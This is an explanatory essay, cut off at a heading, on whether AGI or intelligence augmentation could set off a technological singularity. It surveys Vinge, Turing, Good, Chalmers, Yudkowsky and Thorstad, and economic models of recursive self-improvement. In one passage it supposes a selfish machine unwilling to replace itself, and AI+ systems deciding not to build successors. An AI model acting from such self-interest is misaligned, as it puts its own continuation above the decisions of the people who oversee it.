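# Whether artificial general intelligence or intelligence augmentation is capable enough to set off a technological singularity

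## What a singularity is and what would set one off

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress accelerates beyond human control or prediction. Most writers on the subject describe a feedback loop in which a technology increases the intelligence available for research, the research improves that technology, and the cycle repeats, faster each time. The two candidates for starting the loop are artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, and intelligence augmentation (IA), the use of software tools, genetic selection, drugs or brain implants to increase human mental abilities.

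Whether artificial general intelligence or intelligence augmentation is capable enough to set off a singularity depends partly on the definition of "singularity", and people have used the word to mean quite different things.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved, as 1/x does at zero. The word's use for technology goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, known only from Ulam's memoir of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled that they discussed how technology and ways of life were changing faster and faster, and seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He does not say when they spoke or who chose the word. Just before this, he reports von Neumann's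 remark that mankind might one day lose its present scientific interests. He does not mention machines that design machines.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones. Progress would then go much faster, and he saw no reason why these minds could not make still more intelligent ones in even less time. He compared this change to the evolution of human thought. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it, whereas humans can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would be faster than humans by a similar margin. Vinge's argument rests on his seeing no obstacle to this process, and much later work has been a search for one. He said he would be surprised if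 such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed, and he read von Neumann as describing only ordinary progress. Others don't require superhuman intelligence. The economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the singularity as a period of economic growth so fast that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had already arrived, but he described continuous exponential progress with no decisive tipping point. By Vinge's definition, the singularity arrives only when something smarter than people is driving the progress.

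### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

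Only the awakened computer is AI in the ordinary sense. The other routes include people or start from them, and Vinge spent much of his essay on the networks and interfaces, which he called "intelligence amplification". He thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Building up from a person should be easier than first working out what a person is and then building a machine with all the same abilities. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

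Most of the projects he proposed were modest, such as mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments, software that helps a group work better than its members would alone, and access to networks away from a desk. He thought the Internet was the fastest-moving of these and might reach the singularity before anything else. He was more guarded about direct links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million, but it would require an enormous web of electrodes in exactly the right places. Adding a high-bandwidth channel to those the brain already has would be vastly harder.

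Billions of people have since gained mobile access to networks, without causing anything that Vinge would have called a singularity. A gain in what people can do evidently sets off a singularity only if it helps produce the next gain, and strongly enough to keep the process going.

### The idea of a threshold

Two founders of computing had asked how strong is strong enough, within two years of each other and long before Vinge.

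*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. Near the end of the paper, Turing answered an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's computing engine, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. On that view, a machine's response to an idea dies away like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it. Turing then compared minds with an atomic pile, the early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that fades if the pile is below a critical size, but grows until it destroys the pile if the pile is large enough. He thought that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they are given, and that a smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea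 into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

The comparison implies some arithmetic that he did not do. If each idea prompts *r* further ideas on average, then one idea from outside leads to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas. When *r* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *r*), which is two ideas for *r* = 0.5 and ten for *r* = 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A mind's starting value of *r* therefore matters as much as how far it improves. Raising *r* by 0.09 takes the total from ten to a hundred if *r* starts at 0.9, but only from about 1.1 to about 1.2 if it starts at 0.1.

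Turing claimed little for the comparison, which he counted among his "recitations tending to produce belief". It also concerns ideas that produce more ideas, so a machine could be supercritical in his sense without building a better machine or anything else.

In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948, von Neumann began by noting that living things reproduce without losing complexity, and that over long periods of evolution complex organisms have descended from simple ones. He found this puzzling because an automaton that constructs another must contain a complete description of it and the apparatus for carrying that description out, so each machine ought to be simpler than the one that built it.

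His way out was a design on paper, with three working parts:

1. A constructor reads a coded description and builds whatever it specifies, out of components that float around it in large numbers.
2. A copier duplicates descriptions.
3. A controller runs the other two in turn, inserts the copied description into the finished product and sets it loose.

When the whole assembly is given a description of itself, it builds a second assembly with its own copy of the description, so the second can do the same. The second assembly is no less complex than the first. The description can also specify an additional device, which the assembly makes along with its copy of itself. A random change in that part of the description passes to later generations, much as a mutation does.

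From this von Neumann concluded that complexity tends to degenerate only below a certain minimum level. In lectures of December 1949, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he said that automata below a "critical size" can make only simpler automata, while above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He had no good estimate of the minimum number of components, but guessed that it would be in the millions if they came in one or two dozen simple kinds. He also conceded that the claim would stay vague until someone defined "complication" correctly, which he had not done.

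"Explosive" is too strong a word for what the construction supports. The constructor can build anything it has a description of, but a more complex product needs a longer description, and new descriptions come only from random mutation. To set off a singularity, a machine would have to write better descriptions itself, as researchers do. It would need both the ability to build that von Neumann analysed and the ability to generate ideas that Turing wondered about, and its ideas would have to be for better machines. The statistician I. J. Good combined the two in 1965, when he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design machines better than itself.

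### Terms that shift between authors

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively better mind, which he doubted speed alone could produce. He asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. An AGI need not be either kind. One AGI working at human speed would only add one more competent researcher, and AGI is a candidate trigger for a singularity mainly because people can copy software and run it faster.

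Intelligence augmentation (IA) is broader than Vinge's "amplification" because it also includes his biological route. There is no sharp line between IA and AI. A programmer with an AI assistant is an augmented human, but the more of the work the assistant does, the more the pair looks like an AI system with a supervisor. Vinge expected work on AI to help advance IA, and vice versa.

The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) is more ambiguous. Broadly, it covers any contribution by AI systems to making better AI systems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay of February 2026, applies it to the automation already under way at the leading American AI companies, which covers large fractions of their research and engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is stricter, using "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can entirely build their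 own successors. People who agree on the facts may therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun.

In everyday use, an intelligence explosion is years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Economists define it precisely in their growth models, as capability going to infinity in a finite time. No real system does that, so when a model gives this result, it means that growth becomes very fast and that the model stops applying at some point.

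### Two questions behind the loop

Talk of a loop runs together two questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a technology can do the research that improves it. For AI, the demanding version is R&D automatability, which means that AI systems can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, unaided and at equal cost. A system does not meet this standard if it needs a person to choose its problems and throw out its bad results, or if it does a researcher's work at a hundred times the salary. In Vinge's own account of how the singularity might never happen, hardware progress levels off because engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex design work behind it, and the world is left with very powerful machines and no way to improve them further.

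The other question is whether each gain speeds up the next. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. If a company doubles its staff and its stock of chips every year, its models may well improve faster and faster, but that acceleration depends on the company's spending and may stop when the money runs out.

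An example from apple picking shows how the answers can differ. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm with a robot that helps to pick apples. It responds to the common remark that such agents now contribute to frontier research on their own but take only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that the robot picks as well as a person at the same cost, without help, and trades its apples for upgrades to its own arm. The first upgrade costs 100 apples, which take a day to pick. Each upgrade makes the robot 20 per cent faster but costs 50 per cent more apples than the one before, because higher branches call for better engineering. The second upgrade then takes 150/120 = 1.25 days, the third about 1.56, and the tenth more than a week. The robot's progress slows even though it does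 all the work of improving itself.

If the percentages are swapped, each upgrade makes the robot 50 per cent faster and the price rises by only 20 per cent. The second upgrade then takes 0.8 of a day, the third takes 0.64, and the endless series fits into five days, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. This is an explosion in the growth-model sense, though a real tree would run out of apples first. The robot starts out equally skilled in both orchards, so testing its picking on the first day would not reveal which orchard it was in. The orchards differ in whether the robot's ability rises faster than the price of the next upgrade.

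Acceleration might also sustain itself while people still do part of the research, if each new tool raised the output of a fixed-size staff enough to bring the next tool sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, states the condition in terms of how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, and a company could in principle achieve that rise without replacing its researchers. Two of the nine work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They write in a research note (METR, 2026) that they study the question because capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and they want to know whether to expect an acceleration.

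People already do the research that improves human abilities, so augmented people can do it too. The main uncertainty about augmentation is how much each round improves the researchers and how long a round takes. Engineers can start using a new software tool within days of finishing it, but a child born from an embryo selected for intelligence needs two decades or more to become a scientist.

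## Good's argument that one ultraintelligent machine is enough

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can put it to work designing a better one, and an explosion will follow. That leaves open how good is good enough. In his better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he avoided the problem by starting with a machine that beats people at everything:

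1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

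Vinge quotes the last step with a condition that many people leave out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and he expected it to use very large artificial neural circuits. He was wrong about the date, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

Much of Good's argument is true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must surpass them at designing machines. The fourth step does not follow from the definition, because a machine might design better machines than people do and still be unable to design one better than itself.

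The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by pointing out that the first such machine may be a human design. If so, and if it can design machines more intelligent than any that people can design, it can design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it and every machine after it.

Even so, the sequence might not go far. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, the next improves on it by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none is even 22 per cent more intelligent than the humans who built the first one, so Good's argument works only if the gains don't shrink this quickly.

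### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises:

- There will be AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
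- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster by using foresight. Those who think human-level AI is impossible reject this premise. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

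The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Companies now use machine learning to make AI systems, so this premise looks more likely to be true than it did in 2010.

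Chalmers also considers augmentation. Genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible, and people with enhanced brains might find enhancements that nobody else could, which would start a loop of improvement. But he expects the speed of biological tissue, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit any system with a biological core, so he suspects augmentation would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

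The third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. More formally, he lets *G* be a measure of some ability, such as programming, and *G*′ the highest *G* that a given designer can build into a new system. The thesis is that a designer with 10 per cent more *G* than another also has at least 10 per cent more *G*′. If people can build a system with 1.1 times their own *G*, that system can build one with at least 1.1 times its own, and so on. The *n*th generation can then have at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, which passes a hundred times in the forty-ninth generation.

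The result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent each time looks explosive, but its logarithm only rises in equal steps. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails, and he asks for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence.

A bigger gap is that the thesis covers what a designer *can* build but not how long the work takes. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Even if proportionality held perfectly, the forty-nine generations would take almost 38,000 years. The apple-picking robot slowed down for the same reason.

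Chalmers explains the timing with a separate idea, the speed explosion. He quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, which assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

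Chalmers qualifies all three premises with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or a lack of interest. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, since people may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may decide not to build successors. Good (1962) had already noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. Chalmers treats two other obstacles separately. Returns might diminish, as in the 10, 5, 2.5 series, or programming ability might grow explosively without improving the abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace.

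### What the difference between humans and apes can tell us

Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species are closely related, but humans have been to the Moon. Some writers conclude that, at least near the human level, a small improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it achieves, and that AI may cross the same sharp threshold.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses human evolution mainly as evidence about the returns on improving intelligence. Natural selection has no foresight, and its methods hardly changed while mammals were evolving. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, each step should have taken much longer than the last, and he sees no sign of this in the fossil record. He argues that if a steady, blind process got good returns throughout, minds that get better at improving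 themselves should improve at an accelerating rate.

Yudkowsky finds further support in the size of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, the brain could have shrunk to save energy while thinking just as well. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra brain tissue must have been worth the energy it used, and better mental "software" must have made that tissue more valuable. He concedes that this argument provides almost no numbers.

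He predicts a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a self-improving mind below some level makes a few gains and stalls, while one above it keeps improving rapidly, with little room for outcomes in between. This is Turing's atomic pile analogy, with self-improvements in place of ideas. Good's ultraintelligent machine would then be enough to start the process, but a machine well short of ultraintelligence could also start it.

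Yudkowsky discusses the objection that humans may owe their success to language, which lets people add to what earlier generations knew. Chimpanzees mostly can't do this. If a species crosses this threshold only once, AI cannot repeat the gain by crossing it again. He replies that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past it, since we can't copy skills from one brain to another as AI systems might. But he allows that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little may matter more than all the later steps.

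AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects instead that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and it's unclear that humans are so much better at that than earlier hominids were. Humans are far better at science and engineering, but evolution wasn't selecting for those. If it had been, there would probably have been chimp-sized brains with humanlike but somewhat worse abilities. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI developers are trying to make useful systems all along, so they should see usefulness rise more steadily.

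I think this objection removes most of the case for a sudden jump, but a feedback loop can accelerate without one. AI Impacts addresses the loop separately, observing that positive feedback is common but very rarely becomes fast and lasting enough to dominate. It would change its view if quantitative models suggested very fast growth.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in late 2008, distrusts this way of reasoning. He prefers an "outside view", which compares a new case with similar past ones and ignores theories about its inner workings. He counts four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He infers from their statistics that another may be due within a century or so, after which the economy would double every week to month. That would be a singularity by Pethokoukis's economic definition, so he and Yudkowsky disagree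 mostly about how it would happen. Hanson imagines a whole economy speeding up as people copy emulated human brains, while Yudkowsky imagines one AI improving its own design.

Yudkowsky answers that everyone who takes an outside view picks a different set of past cases. Ray Kurzweil, a forecaster of the singularity, extrapolated the growth of computing power, while someone in an online discussion chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. The complaint is fair, but the evolutionary argument also relies on a doubtful comparison. Yudkowsky himself says that the difficulty of improving a mind almost certainly rises differently for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers.

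### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that a long period of accelerating growth would then make them several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and most advocates expect faster growth. Thorstad also warns that rapid growth often doesn't last. In a 1960 model, the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been.

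His first objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a claim about the burden of proof, which no measurement could settle. Yudkowsky places some of that burden on those who deny an explosion, because they must think that intelligence gets sharply harder to improve soon after the human level. He sees no reason why it should happen there.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's thin evidence for proportionality is stronger. Chalmers remarks that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This is a single case from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It's also doubtful that the difference was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything. The criticism leaves proportionality unsupported but doesn't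 show that it is false. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in a 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version, and the milder word fits his argument better.

### How much harder chips have become to improve

Thorstad's other objections depend on facts that people could in principle measure. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

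His example from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which examines Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper measures research effort as research spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers, so the measure includes equipment as well as people. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a roughly steady rate, but one doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

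The fall doesn't mean that chip researchers became lazy or less able. Harder ideas may not explain all of it either, because when more researchers work at the same time, they duplicate some of each other's work.

The eighteen-fold fall would slow the speed explosion without stopping it, because the fall took place over about 21 doublings. If it was spread evenly, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling of chip speed makes the researchers 100 per cent faster. Adding the extra 14 per cent to every step lengthens the series from four years to about four years and eight months.

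Thorstad anticipates the objection that AI researchers might escape diminishing returns. He says that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it. That is true, but in the chip calculation the researchers improve much faster than the problem gets harder. He also notes that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns.

The calculation generously assumes that doubling the hardware doubles research output. Thorstad objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth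 in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

This could stop the loop. Suppose research ability starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each doubling of computing power. The first doubling raises it by 100 per cent, but the eighth raises it by only 12.5 per cent. That is less than the 14 per cent needed to keep up, so progress slows from then on.

Scores in chess or Go may not measure the right thing, however. Both games use Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure. For a feedback loop, the obvious one is how much useful research a system does per day, which game ratings don't measure.

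### Physical limits and bottlenecks

Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them closer produces dangerous heat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a limit somewhere. The limit matters only if growth reaches it before machines have far outstripped people. Yudkowsky calculates that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that the brain gives off about a million times as much heat per operation as physics requires. On those figures, a mind might run a million times faster than ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Physical limits may therefore stop one technology, such as the silicon chip, long before they stop every route to a faster mind.

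Bottlenecks could limit the speedup much sooner. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the remaining tenth doesn't, the whole process can't run more than ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths a hundredfold makes the whole about 9.2 times faster, and speeding it up a millionfold makes the whole just under ten times faster. AI research depends on mining, building factories and generating power, and a company can't make all of those thousands of times faster overnight. This is also the main weakness in my calculation about chips, because programs that think twice as fast don't build a factory in half the time.

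Yudkowsky's answer, published a decade before Thorstad's paper, is that an AI would choose improvements that don't require factories. He compares an investment that multiplies an AI's ability by 100 in a year with one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour. If the AI could repeat the second every hour for a year, its ability would grow about 6,300-fold. The numbers are only illustrative, but rewriting software is much quicker than building a chip plant.

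Thorstad suggests that software may have little room left to improve, because computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time. He gives no figure for how close these methods are to the best possible performance. The eighteen-fold figure describes chips, so it doesn't show how much room software has either. To test the software version of the loop, researchers would have to estimate how much more research each further gain in algorithms requires, as Bloom and colleagues did for transistors.

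## An economic test of whether AI progress can sustain itself

In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists attempted such a test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measured software progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. A company that learns to train an equally good model with half the computing power has doubled its algorithmic efficiency. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

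AI companies also hired more researchers and bought more chips throughout those years, so the economists ask whether progress would keep speeding up without that growth.

### Growth with a fixed research staff

They start from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for research labour, a common version of it is:

new improvements per year = *c* × *L*ᵐ × *A*ᵏ

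Here *c*, *m* and *k* are constants. The exponent *k* is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If *k* is 0.6, a 1 per cent rise in *A* lets the same staff find 0.6 per cent more improvements a year. A higher *A* can help researchers, for instance by making experiments cheaper, but it also means they have already used up the easier ideas. *k* is the net of these two effects and can be negative.

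The growth rate of *A* is the year's new improvements divided by *A*, so with a fixed staff it is proportional to *A*ᵏ⁻¹. If *k* is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero as *A* rises. If *k* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially. If *k* is above 1, each gain raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself.

Small differences in *k* have enormous effects. Suppose that *A* starts by growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, at which it would triple in a year:

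| *k* | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in *A* | *A* after 4 years | *A* after 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 times the first rate | 13 times its starting value | 15 times |
| 1 | unchanged | 81 times | 141 times |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the first rate | about 40,000 times | 10 billion times |

When *k* is 1.2, *A* reaches infinity after 1/(1.1 × 0.2) ≈ 4.55 years, just over two weeks after the time in the last column of the table. This is an intelligence explosion in the sense used in growth models.

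No real system would reach infinity. The equation assumes that *k* stays at 1.2 for ever, but some algorithms can be improved only so far. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. The equation also assumes that each improvement helps researchers the moment they find it. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't reach infinity unless the time for one turn of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. A company that needs a month to find an improvement, train a model with it and put the model to work completes only 54 turns in four and a half years, and 54 finite gains don't multiply to infinity. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

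Bloom and colleagues found that *k* seems to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and other studies suggest the same for software and AI algorithms. Progress by a fixed staff of human researchers would therefore slow down.

### Adding AI to the staff

The economists then let AI contribute to the research. Better algorithms, together with training compute, increase AI capability, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises capability by 2 per cent, and that each 1 per cent rise in capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.3 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Adding a direct effect of *A* of 0.2 gives a total elasticity of new improvements with respect to *A* of 0.8, so progress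 still fizzles out. If each 1 per cent rise in capability raised the rate of new improvements by 0.5 per cent instead, the total would be 1.2.

Progress sustains its own acceleration when this total exceeds 1, whether or not AI does all the research.

Nobody has measured these elasticities directly. The economists therefore subtract the direct effect from both sides of the condition and divide by what remains on the right, which leaves a product that must exceed 1:

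return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to *A*

The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in *A* from 1 per cent more research effort. When *A* grows at a steady rate, this return equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. "Effort" combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments, so the calculation assumes that they all add to the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Without that assumption, the history of human research would provide little evidence about research by AI.

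### The threshold of 15 per cent

For its calibration, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that *A* and research effort each triple every year, so the return to research is 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Judging by past AI models, tripling training compute adds about 7 points to the score, and the economists assume that tripling *A* does the same.

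Suppose that a company triples *A* and wants the next tripling to take no longer. With a return of 1, it needs three times the research effort. If it can't hire people or buy chips, the increase must come from the 7 points of capability it has just gained. Each ECI point must then raise AI R&D productivity by at least 15 per cent as a continuous rate, or nearly 17 per cent compounded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 17 per cent more productive.

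This approach avoids Chalmers's difficulty that proportionality depends on the scale used for intelligence. If Epoch doubled every model's score on its index, each point would add half as much research but each gain in *A* would add twice as many points, so the product of the two wouldn't change.

To estimate the actual productivity gain, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't shown convincingly that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Meeting the condition would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

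The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the economists themselves say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Staff labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times faster doesn't make research four times faster.

But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the economists think the return per point has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made staff 20 per cent more productive and the last 8 produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last 8 would then have raised productivity by 15 per cent on the continuous scale, which is almost exactly the threshold. The 9 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about how much the next model will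 help, even if it's right about the past.

### How far the inputs can move the result

The threshold is no firmer than the productivity estimate. The figure for *A* is from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Estimates for the whole of training are higher, and replacing the tripling with the alternatives that the economists list gives quite different thresholds:

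| Yearly growth in *A* | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | pretraining at the largest scale | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | all of training | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | all of training | 7 per cent |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9 per cent per point would already be enough to sustain the loop. The economists' conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which study of algorithmic progress they use.

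Growth in research effort is also uncertain. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, with no matching increase in the growth of *A*, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. The formula for the return also holds only while *A* grows steadily, so it would stop holding during a self-sustaining acceleration.

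Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats the uncertainty more systematically by separating the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over. With fixed computing power and human labour, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. He estimates that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, but that its efficiency is improving at about the minimum rate required.

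When Tadepalli ran his model many times with different plausible inputs, 49 per cent of the runs produced a self-sustaining acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than any other input. The 49 per cent depends on the ranges he chose and on past trends continuing, so it isn't a forecast. Forecasters whom METR consulted in August 2025 answered a different question, whether the growth rate of effective compute (roughly, *A* multiplied by training compute) would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) put it at 8 per cent.

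### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argues that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply a gap of less than twofold. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to do so autonomously at some point, but he thinks diminishing returns would still dampen the process.

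The two estimates probably differ mostly because the economists use staff members' opinions of how much faster they work, while Naam gives more weight to OpenAI's internal records. In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he points out that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Replacing the fourfold gain in the economists' calculation with 1.6 gives 3 per cent a point. That is below the threshold by a factor of about five, at the lower end of Naam's range of five to ten.

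That substitution is only a rough check, because the OpenAI records don't cover the same 16 points of progress. Experiment counts may also understate the gain from AI, since an AI that helped researchers choose better experiments would speed up their work without raising the count, and a shortage of chips would hold the count down however good the AI was. Self-reports probably overstate the gain, so the true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

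### If AI did all the research

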